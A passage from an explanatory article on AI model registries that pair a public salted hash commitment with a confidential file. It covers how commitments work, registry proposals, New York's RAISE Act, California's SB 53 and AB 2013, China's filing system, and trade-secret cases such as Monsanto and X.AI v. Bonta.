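# AI registries that publish a cryptographic commitment and keep the model's details confidential

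## What a public commitment with a confidential file is

An AI registry is an official list of AI models kept by a government or by another body on its behalf. The developer of a model (the company or group that trains it) files an entry. The regulator (the public body that runs the registry or enforces the duty to register) can then see who is responsible for the model and what the developer has disclosed about it. Similar registers have long been common in other fields. Drug makers, chemical suppliers and companies that handle nuclear material all file entries with public authorities, and much of what they file stays confidential.

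Some designs for AI registries divide each entry into a public record and a confidential file. The public record may contain only a name, a date and a cryptographic commitment, which is a short value that fixes the contents of the confidential file without revealing them. The file contains records of the training data, test results, and perhaps the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which, together with its code, make up the model. Only the regulator or an auditor may see this file. An auditor is an outside body that has access to check claims about the model but lacks a regulator's legal powers. In some versions, the file never leaves the developer, and officials inspect it there.

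The commitment is public because people who use a model, or are affected by it, want to know that the developer cannot quietly replace it after a regulator has examined it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the edit problem: whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Publishing the weights would largely solve the problem, since anyone could then compare copies, but developers have strong reasons to refuse. The most advanced commercial models cost on the order of tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), and much of that value is in the weights. Publication is also irreversible, and Bluemke and colleagues point out that the developer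 then has no technical means of preventing a dangerous use.

### How a commitment works

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 gives 64 characters whether the file is one word or a terabyte of weights. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two words differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but nobody could tell from their hashes that they were almost identical.

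Now take a developer who has tested a model on 200 dangerous requests and has written the outcome in a one-line file: "refused 187 of 200". The developer wants to fix this result today and keep it private until next year. Publishing the hash of the line looks like enough, but it is not. Only 201 results are possible, from 0 to 200, so a curious journalist can hash all 201 lines in under a second and see which one matches. The cure is a salt, a secret random value that the developer hashes together with the line:

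c = H(salt ‖ line)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins the two parts end to end, and c is the commitment that the developer publishes. With a 256-bit salt, the journalist would have to try about 10^77 salts for every candidate line, so c reveals nothing useful about the score. Cryptographers call this property hiding. Next year the developer opens the commitment by handing over the salt and the line, and anyone who receives them can recompute c and compare it with the published value. Suppose that by then the developer would prefer the score to be "refused 199 of 200". To pass off the new line as the old one, the developer would need a second salt that gives the same c when joined to the new line. Nobody knows a feasible way to find one, and cryptographers call this property binding.

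Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) give the general form of a commitment scheme in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. An algorithm Commit(m; ρ) takes a message m and a fresh random value ρ, which serves as the salt, and returns a commitment. The scheme is hiding if the commitment reveals nothing about m, and binding if nobody can feasibly open the same commitment to two different messages. The message can be any digital data, from one line of text to a complete set of weights. A developer with many items can combine their hashes in a Merkle tree, whose single top value commits to all of them, and can then reveal the items one at a time.

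In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) give two main reasons to commit to a message. One is to show that you knew something before a certain event. The other is to show that the message does not depend on information that came out later. For example, a developer who commits to a model's weights before seeing an auditor's test questions can show later that it did not tune the weights to those questions.

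Two other tools let outsiders learn something about a file while it stays confidential. A zero-knowledge proof lets them verify that a statement about hidden data is true without learning anything else about the data. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Its hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code and data loaded in the enclave.

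### Who can check what

Four parties deal with a registry entry, and the commitment is worth something different to each of them.

| Party | What it holds | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the file and the salt | Whether a file that someone attributes to it is the one it committed to |
| Regulator | The public record, plus the file and salt or supervised access to them | Whether the file matches the commitment; what the file contains; with inspection powers, whether the contents are accurate |
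| Auditor | The public record, plus whatever access the developer or regulator grants | Whether the model it tested matches the commitment, by recomputing the value or by relying on a proof or attestation |
| Public | The public record | Whether the commitment has stayed the same since it appeared; after an opening, whether the file matches it |

Until a commitment is opened, an outsider cannot tell whether the published value came from a real file, because 64 characters typed at random look just like a hash. The outsider has to rely on a regulator or auditor who has recomputed the value from the file and confirms that it matches.

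A published commitment gives the public a check on the regulator as well as on the developer. Bluemke and colleagues describe a recursive oversight problem, in which an institution that oversees confidential information becomes very knowledgeable itself and somebody has to oversee it in turn. If a regulator helped a developer replace an embarrassing file with a better one, the new file would not match the public value, and the first opening would expose the swap. The commitment would not stop the regulator from misreading the original file, or from reading it correctly and saying nothing.

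Access to the file varies most among auditors, since some receive it and others never see it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a bank that scores borrowers with a proprietary model. The bank gives the auditor a commitment to the model and a zero-knowledge proof about a particular score. By checking the proof against the commitment, the auditor gets evidence that the committed model produced the score, without seeing the model. Balan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which the developer opens its public commitment for a regulator, while ordinary users rely on proofs that the outputs they receive are consistent with it.

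This works only if somebody keeps the file and the salt. Nobody can turn a hash back into the data it came from, so if the developer loses or destroys the only copy of either, the public can never check the hash against anything. If a confidential file exists without a public commitment, outsiders have to trust the custodian that the file has not been altered.

### What the pairing can and cannot establish

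If a file and salt reproduce the published value, the file has not changed. Suppose a regulator receives a file in March and a court asks for it in November, after an accident. If the recomputed value matches the public one, the court has the March file, bit for bit. A mismatch shows that something differs but not how much, because a corrected typing error in a training record and a wholly retrained model both produce a new and unrelated value.

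Two recipients can also use the commitment to check that they hold the same file. A regulator in one country and an auditor in another can each recompute the value from their own copy and the salt. If both results match the public record, the copies are identical, and neither has had to send the other anything confidential. This check would reveal whether a developer had given one of them frank test results and the other a more flattering version.

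Finally, the commitment can establish that the file existed by a certain date. Nobody can compute the hash of a file that does not yet exist, so if a public record dated 1 June contains the commitment, the file existed by then, and it may be much older. This reasoning depends on the record's date being correct, and a careless or dishonest registry could get it wrong.

A commitment does not show that the file is true. A developer can invent a test score, hash it with a good salt and publish a valid commitment. But if an investigator later finds that the tests never took place, the commitment prevents the developer from claiming to have filed something else.

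The pairing also cannot show that the file is complete. The hash covers only what the developer put in the file, so it cannot reveal a failed test run that stayed on a laptop, a set of copyrighted books missing from the training records, or a second model that nobody registered. A regulator has to look for such omissions by other means, such as inspections, interviews and comparison with other records.

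A match identifies a model but does not show that it is safe, since a dangerous model can be hashed too. Even a favourable test result backed by a proof has limits. Luck and colleagues showed that a model can pass a cryptographic audit and still do badly on fresh data. A registry that presents the commitment next to an official logo encourages readers to mistake the public record for official approval.

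### From closed registers to published hashes

The best-known early proposals for AI registries did not include cryptographic commitments. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called on governments to register large generative models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would have had to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to the registry in confidence, but would not have had to hand over the model or the training data. To enforce registration, the proposal would have made it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the European Union's draft AI Act, which would then have put details of such models in a public database.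 They thought it reasonable to protect some commercial details to encourage innovation.

A registry of this kind holds descriptions of models, but nothing in the proposal ties a description to a specific set of weights. An official who wanted to know whether the model on sale was the one described would have to ask the developer.

A year later, Hadfield and three colleagues published a much fuller design. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should file before deployment, including the number of parameters, the computing power used in training, the type and origin of the training data, security measures and the results of the developer's own evaluations. Only approved people inside government would have access, partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse. Test results could show a malicious reader how to draw out a hazardous capability,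 and details of a model's structure could feed a race between developers.

McKernon and colleagues allowed one exception. Because businesses would have to use registered models only, the public needed a way to look up whether a given developer had registered a given model. The administrators would keep a searchable list, assign each model a unique identifier and issue digital certificates, like those behind the padlock in a web browser. This comes close to a public record with a confidential file, but the list of contents includes no hash of the weights. The identifier is a label chosen by an administrator, and it would stay the same if the developer replaced the weights. To keep up with changes, McKernon and colleagues asked developers to confirm or update their entries twice a year. They also let developers group related models into families and keep full information on only the most capable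 ones. A customer could check whether a model is on the list, but not whether the model in use today is the one in the file.

Bluemke and colleagues had already raised that second question in 2023. They sketched a trusted registry of models, audits and findings. Users could combine the registry with cryptographic evidence that a prediction came from the audited model and not from a later substitute. The sketch was a few paragraphs long and left the technical work to others.

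Much of that work dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from researchers and from trials between developers and evaluators. In the auditing design of *IMMACULATE* (2026), a company publishes a hash commitment to its language model at deployment and keeps the model confidential. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment built from enclaves that gives regulators evidence of how a model behaved without showing them the weights. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported in August 2026 that it had tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a live trial inside an enclave on Google's side. Both parties approved the code before the encrypted weights and test questions went in, and neither had to reveal its weights or questions to the other.

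A day after that report, a short proposal by Audrey Tang combined these pieces into one procedure. Tang was formerly Taiwan's digital minister and is now, according to the interview programme Doom Debates (2026), the country's ambassador at large for cyberspace governance. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) starts from an invitation to help the company SpaceXAI release its "For You" recommendation engine. Releasing the running weights could have led to fraud, and it would not have established which system the company had released. Language models have the same problem. A developer publishes safety assessments of a new model, but outsiders cannot confirm that the assessed system is the one on offer, or that the test record is complete. The name "Model 4.5" may refer to a different model tomorrow than it does today. Tang proposes three steps.

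1. Each snapshot of a model that a developer deploys carries an identity hash as part of its name. The developer runs it under deterministic inference, a setting in which the same input always gives the same output, so that others can later replay what it did.
2. The developer runs its safety tests inside an enclave, which produces an unalterable record: complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
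3. The developer places a file with the same hash as the deployed system in escrow, under a schedule for its release that it has committed to in advance. Release might come, for example, "when public models already dominate on all tracked risks". Anyone can then check the old hash and the old transcripts against the file.

Tang also proposes using zero-knowledge proofs before release to show that the committed model produced particular outputs. The third step sets the proposal apart from the earlier registries. Hadfield and colleagues and McKernon and colleagues planned for confidentiality with no end date, but Tang treats it as temporary and wants the developer to set the terms for ending it before anyone knows what the file will reveal.

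The text is about a page long and doesn't specify who holds the file in escrow or who decides that public models have caught up. It also mentions no regulator and no duty to take part, so a developer with something to hide could decline. The 2024 design is stronger on these points because it has a legal duty, an official custodian and fines. It lacks only a value that identifies the model, which Tang's identity hash would supply if the registry required it as a field of the public record.

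Probably no national registry does this today. McKernon and colleagues surveyed the registration schemes of New York City, China, the European Union and the United States in 2024. They found mostly basic facts such as names, contact details and purposes, and they mention no hash of the weights. Tang wrote in August 2026 that releases of the most advanced models carry no build identity of this kind, so it is unlikely that a government was already collecting and publishing one. Neither text covers all the world's registries as of the end of 2026, and a recent change in one country could be missing from both.

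## Deciding what is public and what is confidential

Readers learn very little from a registry that publishes only a name, a date and a hash, but publishing the whole file would give rivals and attackers the model. Most of what a developer could file is more sensitive than a name and less sensitive than the model itself, so the regulator has to decide item by item what to publish.

Each item can have one of three levels of access. A public item appears in the public record. A regulator item goes into the confidential file, and the regulator keeps a copy. An inspection-only item stays with the developer, where officials can examine it but not take a copy. Committing to an item is no substitute for publishing it, because people can't find mistakes in a test report from its hash. At best, they can use the hash to confirm, years later, that a mistake was there from the start.

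### Four questions about each item

1. Who needs the item, and what would they do with it? "The public" is too vague an answer. A hospital that buys a model needs to know which company answers for it, and a novelist may want to know whether the training data included pirated books. If nobody can name a use, the registry has no reason to collect the item.
2. What would a competitor or an attacker gain from it? The two want different things. A competitor would like to know how large the model is, which is of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. A list of the dangerous requests that the model answered is worth a great deal to an attacker and much less to a competitor.
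3. Would a coarser version serve? A range can often stand in for a number, and a category for a list of names.
4. Does anyone outside the developer need to hold it? Thieves can steal any copy, and a regulator's computers may be less secure than the developer's. If an official can do the job by looking at the item on site, nobody else has to store it.

An item is public unless whoever wants it kept confidential can say what harm publishing it would do. If publishing the exact version would help a competitor or attacker in a specific way, the registry publishes a coarser version and the regulator keeps the exact one. If the regulator doesn't need a copy, the exact version stays with the developer.

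Items also need checking in combination, because two harmless figures can give away a third. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a registry publishes C = 3 × 10^26 and N = 10^12. A competitor divides the first by six times the second and learns that the developer trained on about 50 trillion tokens, which the developer never disclosed. If the registry gives C only as somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27, the same sum gives anything from 17 to 167 trillion, and the competitor has learned very little.

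For a company that sells access to a model and keeps the weights to itself, the questions sort ten common items as follows.

| Item | Level | Coarser public version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Public | Not needed | Customers and injured people need to know who is responsible, and a company that sells a model has already made its name known |
| Model name and date | Public | Not needed | Users need them to find the entry. They could reveal a launch plan, so they appear on the day of release |
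| Commitment | Public | Not needed | Outsiders can detect a swapped file only if they have the value, and with a good salt it reveals nothing |
| Training compute | Regulator | A range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 operations | The regulator needs the figure to apply legal thresholds, and rivals could use it to estimate costs |
| Parameter count | Regulator | None | Together with compute it gives away the amount of training data, and few customers would decide anything on the basis of it |
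| Architecture | Inspection only | Kind of model, and what it takes in and produces | Rivals could copy design choices that took costly experiments to find, and officials rarely need to keep the details |
| Data sources | Regulator | Broad categories and the period covered | Rights holders and researchers can use the categories, but a full list tells rivals which data to buy |
| Dangerous-capability results | Regulator | Overall results and who ran the tests | The regulator needs the transcripts to judge the tests, and attackers could learn from them which requests succeed |
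| Security measures | Inspection only | The standard met and who checked it | A detailed plan would help a thief, and an inspector can test the access controls on site |
| Weights | Inspection only | None beyond the commitment | Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's controls, and officials can recompute the hash on site |

Some of these placements are debatable. A regulator could reasonably publish the parameter count if it kept the compute figure vague. It might also want to hold copies of the most dangerous models' weights, in case a developer goes out of business. If anyone can download a model's weights, several of the lower rows become public automatically, and the commitment is the hash of a public file.

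Dangerous-capability results need the most care in separating what is public from what is confidential. If a developer publishes that its model refused 187 of 200 dangerous requests, an attacker learns that some requests get through, but the transcripts would also show which thirteen. The score can therefore be public while the transcripts stay with the regulator. For a very specific test, such as one about a single pathogen, even the score might reveal too much.

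### Where New York and California draw the line

New York is about to start a register of AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on March 27, 2026 (the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer renews it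 every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the registration portal opened on November 10.

The office will publish a list of the developers who have filed, without their contact details. This is a register of companies, and the statement they file need not include a model name or a hash. The list does show a little about compute, because each company on it has trained, or has begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations.

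The developer publishes information about the models themselves on its own website. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must separately publish a framework that describes in detail how it manages these risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Neither document has to include the model's parameter count, architecture, exact compute or data sources.

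Some information goes only to the office. Large developers send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. The Act exempts both kinds of report from the state's public-records law, but the exemption for risk summaries cites section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This error probably comes from copying California's text, where the matching reference is correct. From 2028 the office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes anonymous, aggregated information on incidents.

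California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and was the model for much of this. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the transparency reports have the same contents, and the confidential summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where only staff with a specific need to know may read them. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California requires no disclosure statement, so it has no equivalent of New York's list.

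The two laws have almost identical wording on redactions. A developer may redact parts of the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

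Only the developer has to keep the unredacted text. Neither redaction clause requires the developer to send it to an official or gives an official the right to read it, though an attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol and required developers to keep it for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Under the current laws, a developer could discard the unredacted text after five years even if the model were still in use.

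### China's filing numbers

In China, the public mainly sees a list of services and their filing numbers. Under rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, providers whose services could sway public opinion must file their name, the type of service and algorithm, and a self-assessment report with the Cyberspace Administration, then display their filing number prominently on their website or app. Rules for generative AI from 2023 extend the filing duty to chatbots and similar services and add a security assessment. The administration publishes lists of the generative services that have completed the process, but not the assessments.

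A user in China can look up a number to confirm that a provider has filed, but can't see what the provider told the officials. The number identifies the filing and doesn't depend on which weights the provider is running, much like the identifiers that McKernon and colleagues proposed. The European Union's AI Act also divides its register into a public section and a non-public one for sensitive uses such as law enforcement.

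### What a hash of the unredacted document would add

Neither state law requires anything that ties the redacted document to the full one, and China's filing rules do not require a hash. No proposal to add one appears in these laws, so the following is an inference from their wording and from how commitments work.

Suppose a developer publishes a 60-page framework in January 2027 with one paragraph blacked out. In a note beside it, the developer explains that the paragraph describes a security procedure and that publishing it would help intruders. In 2029 thieves steal the weights, and the attorney general asks to see the paragraph. The developer produces one that requires two people to approve every copy of the weights. It fits the gap and matches the note, but the developer could have written it last week. Replacing the text would be illegal, but the attorney general would have to prove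 it with emails, backups or employees' testimony.

Now suppose that the developer had printed one more line on the cover of the published version:

c = H(salt ‖ unredacted document)

The attorney general asks for the document and the salt, recomputes c and compares it with the published value. If the two match, the paragraph is the one from 2027. If they differ, the developer has to explain why. The check requires a trustworthy record that the published line dates from 2027, since a developer can edit its own website.

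The salt is essential here because an outsider already has almost the whole document and could otherwise check guesses at the rest against the commitment. If the framework is a plain text file and the only redaction is a parameter count below 10 trillion, given in whole billions, the outsider has only about 10,000 versions to try.

The hash would also make the duty to keep records more exact. Both laws require the developer to retain "the unredacted information", which a retyped copy would probably satisfy. A hash can be checked only against the identical file, so the developer would have to preserve that file and its salt. Publishing the hash would also expose unannounced edits. A large developer has to publish a new version of its framework only when it makes a material change, so it could soften the hidden paragraph, decide that the change was immaterial, and leave outsiders unaware. If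 the hash were on the cover, the edited text would no longer match it, and the developer would have to publish a new value or fail the next check.

A reader cannot tell from a hash whether a redacted paragraph deserved to be secret. A developer could black out an embarrassing test result, call it a trade secret and still produce a valid commitment. A reader also could not use a single hash of the full document to confirm that the rest of the document was published unaltered, because the check requires the entire text. If the developer instead hashed each paragraph separately, with its own salt, and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree, readers could check the visible paragraphs at once, and the developer could later open only the hidden one.

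New York could probably adopt such a rule without new legislation. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office can decide what else a disclosure statement must contain and consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California would probably have to amend its statute, because SB 53 gives the responsible agency no broad power to make rules, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm DWT. Both laws could also become targets of federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI, according to the same analysis. A developer in either state could publish the hash voluntarily, which would take a few seconds of computing and some care in storing the salt.

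### When the rules themselves are secret

The US federal government has gone further and kept its rules for testing models confidential. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for testing advanced models before release. Developers who volunteer give the government access for up to thirty days. The White House completed the framework in August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would receive the details. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

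Outsiders know about the framework mainly through unnamed sources. These sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) noted that the June order allows officials to classify the benchmarking process and lets the NSA's director decide which models are covered. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework requires developers to hash the models they submit.

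In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review powerful models before release and that some of the technical detail should stay classified. But she argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will be subject to review. She points to export controls, for which the US government has for decades published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. For AI, she would have the government keep its technical findings secret but publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

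A published threshold does have a drawback, because a developer can train a model to stay just below it. De Mooy concedes this for thresholds based on computing power, and would use them only as a first screen alongside tests of dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Reed's view* agrees that secret testing does little for public confidence, but suggests that the government has not yet developed much of a testing method to hide. If so, publishing the little that exists would reveal few secrets and would let outside specialists help improve it.

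A government that insisted on secrecy could still publish a salted hash of its framework, with a new one for each revision, though this too is inference and no official has proposed it. A company treated strictly in October could then show a court, or a congressional committee with access to the text, whether the rules were the same as in August. The public would at least see how often the rules changed.

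### How much to publish

One reason to publish more is that a regulator has a limited number of specialists, who may not notice that a test measured the wrong thing or that an important risk is missing. Publishing the method and overall results lets people with other expertise look for such errors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended the RAISE Act, opens with findings that public trust would benefit from more access to information about these models, and that transparency can also advance accountability and competition.

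Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. They depend on those companies for technical knowledge, and their staff may hope to work there. If an official reads a worrying report and does nothing, a commitment won't reveal it. Other people can notice only if they can read at least part of the report. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let private verifiers share the work of examinations only once the market for them was strong enough to resist capture, and the government would always carry out some examinations itself. The plan would also put every developer's safety framework in a public catalog.

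Secrecy can also favour established companies. Stan (2026) argues this about the federal framework in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The large developers have read the framework and the developers of open models mostly have not, so a newcomer has to guess at rules that its competitors can plan around.

Those who favour narrower publication can point to harms that can't be undone. A regulator can release a report it withheld by mistake, but it can't recall a list of successful attacks once people have copied it. McKernon and colleagues proposed restricting access to test results for this reason. Publication also helps rivals, both domestic and foreign. It may make the filings worse too, because a developer that expects competitors and opponents in court to read its risk assessment has good reason to write a bland one. ARI's own plan recognises a need for confidentiality.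 Developers would file quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and the public would see only a yearly summary.

The two sides disagree about some items more than others. Knowing that a review took place, how long it lasted, what it concluded and which thresholds led to it is useful to almost everyone and gives an attacker little help. Successful attack prompts and detailed security plans help an attacker directly, and few members of the public could use them. Test methods are harder to classify, because researchers need them to find errors but developers could use them to train a model to pass. A regulator could publish a cryptographic commitment to the test questions in advance, keep the questions confidential while the test is in use and publish them when it retires the test.

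Training data is probably the most contested item. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work, while the developer may consider its list of sources one of its most valuable secrets. California's AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data, has led to a lawsuit over trade secrets.

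## Handling trade-secret claims

The lawsuit over AB 2013 raises a problem that most registries will eventually face. When a developer objects that an item is a trade secret, the regulator has to decide whether the objection is sound, how much it can still publish, and whether it will owe the developer money if it publishes anyway. The answers are clearest in American law because the leading cases are American.

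### What publication destroys

A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because the company has kept it from competitors. LawAI, a legal research institute, stresses that both the secrecy and the value that comes from it are necessary. A trade secret can be a recipe, a customer list or a record of failed experiments. The owner doesn't register it, and the protection lasts until the secret gets out. A competitor who discovers the same thing independently has done nothing wrong.

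Publication destroys a trade secret, but not a patent or copyright. This matters more to AI developers than to most companies because they have little other legal protection. Musser (2026) points out in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights are produced by a mathematical process, so they lack the human author that copyright requires. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, and much of the progress in AI comes from better data and accumulated know-how, which are hard to describe in a patent application. A developer whose weights became public would probably have no other property right in them.

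Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), owners lose their trade-secret right when they disclose the secret to people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". Showing a secret to an official who has a legal duty to keep it confidential is much like showing it to an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The Trade Secrets Act imposes that duty on federal employees by making unauthorised disclosure a crime. Private auditors are not federal employees, so a registry that sends them files has to bind them by contract or by a rule of its own.

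### Monsanto's pesticide data

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it filed with the US government to register its pesticides. Amendments to the pesticide law in 1978 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use one company's data when judging a later company's application, and to disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids. A trial court agreed and blocked the provisions.

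The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. But it held that whether disclosure took that property depended on what the law had guaranteed when Monsanto filed the data, and it grouped the filings into three periods.

| Date of filing | What the law provided at the time | Would disclosure or use by EPA be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about disclosure of safety data, apart from the general Trade Secrets Act | No |
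| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A company could mark data as trade secrets, and EPA could not then disclose them or use them for another applicant without consent | Yes, if it broke that guarantee and the company did not receive adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, payment from later applicants for up to fifteen years, and public access to most health and safety data | No |

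The test was whether the government had upset a "reasonable investment-backed expectation", which is what a company could fairly count on when it spent the money. A company that filed in 1979 knew the terms and accepted them because it wanted to sell pesticides. One that filed in 1970 had no promise to rely on, and the Court thought it could have foreseen that the government might one day favour disclosure in an industry that already worried the public. Justice O'Connor did not join that part of the opinion. The government had given an explicit guarantee, which it could now break, only to companies that filed in the middle period.

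Even then, the Court held that the trial court should not have blocked the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation, first through arbitration and then, if that fell short, from the federal government.

If a registry's filing form assures developers that "all submissions will remain confidential", the regulator may have to compensate them for publishing a test report ten years later. The form should instead list which items stay confidential, for how long, who may read them, and on what grounds the regulator may publish them early. If the terms change, each filing should remain under the terms in force on its filing date, as shown in the public record.

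Musser similarly recommends that, where a developer needs a government licence, the government decline to promise permanent secrecy so that it keeps the option of publishing later. Courts might not accept this. Musser notes that some scholars think the government cannot lawfully make a company give up its property in return for a licence. The Supreme Court limited the *Monsanto* reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for part of the crop. A registry limited to models that could help someone build a weapon would probably resemble the pesticide scheme in *Monsanto* more than a registry covering every chatbot would.

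A law that orders publication carries more risk. Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose their formulas, and in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* a federal appeals court struck down the whole statute. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys the property completely, and the other relied on a more flexible test that weighs several factors. Musser points out that the Massachusetts law had no procedure for compensating the companies.

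### X.AI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that is available to the public in the state to post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the data they used to develop the system. The extracts from the court's order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) list twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the data are under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The statute has no exception for trade secrets, according to LawAI, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact them.

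xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. A day later, PPC Land (2026) reports, xAI posted a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that the law required more.

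On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. He accepted that the company had standing to sue, since it risked enforcement and the state had not ruled that out. But to get the injunction, xAI first had to show that it would probably win the case, and he was not persuaded on any of the three claims.

The judge agreed that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, but a company has to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows. xAI's takings claim failed because the company had written mostly about the industry and did not allege that its own datasets were unique, unusual in size or cleaned in a distinctive way. Jones Walker, a law firm, quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development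 industry". The judge therefore did not have to decide whether publishing a real secret under AB 2013 would be a taking.

xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge found that the summaries probably count as commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not "more extensive than necessary". The judge rejected the suggestion that no consumer could use such information, but wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim and that later evidence might show the summaries to be of little use.

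On vagueness, he noted that the statute lists its topics in detail and that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

None of this is a final ruling. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18, 2026, and the trial court paused its proceedings during the appeal. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court had not published a decision by November 28 and that developers still have to comply. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the statute leaves its list of required information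 open-ended.

If a court reaches the takings question, both sides can cite *Monsanto*. California can argue that it never promised xAI that its data sources would stay secret, so the company resembles a pesticide maker that filed before 1972. xAI can respond that it did not file anything in return for a licence. AB 2013 also covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it became law. LawAI thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim, since a developer could not have planned for a duty that did not yet exist. A registry can avoid that argument by applying new publication duties only to models whose training starts after it announces the duties.

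### Confidential chemicals

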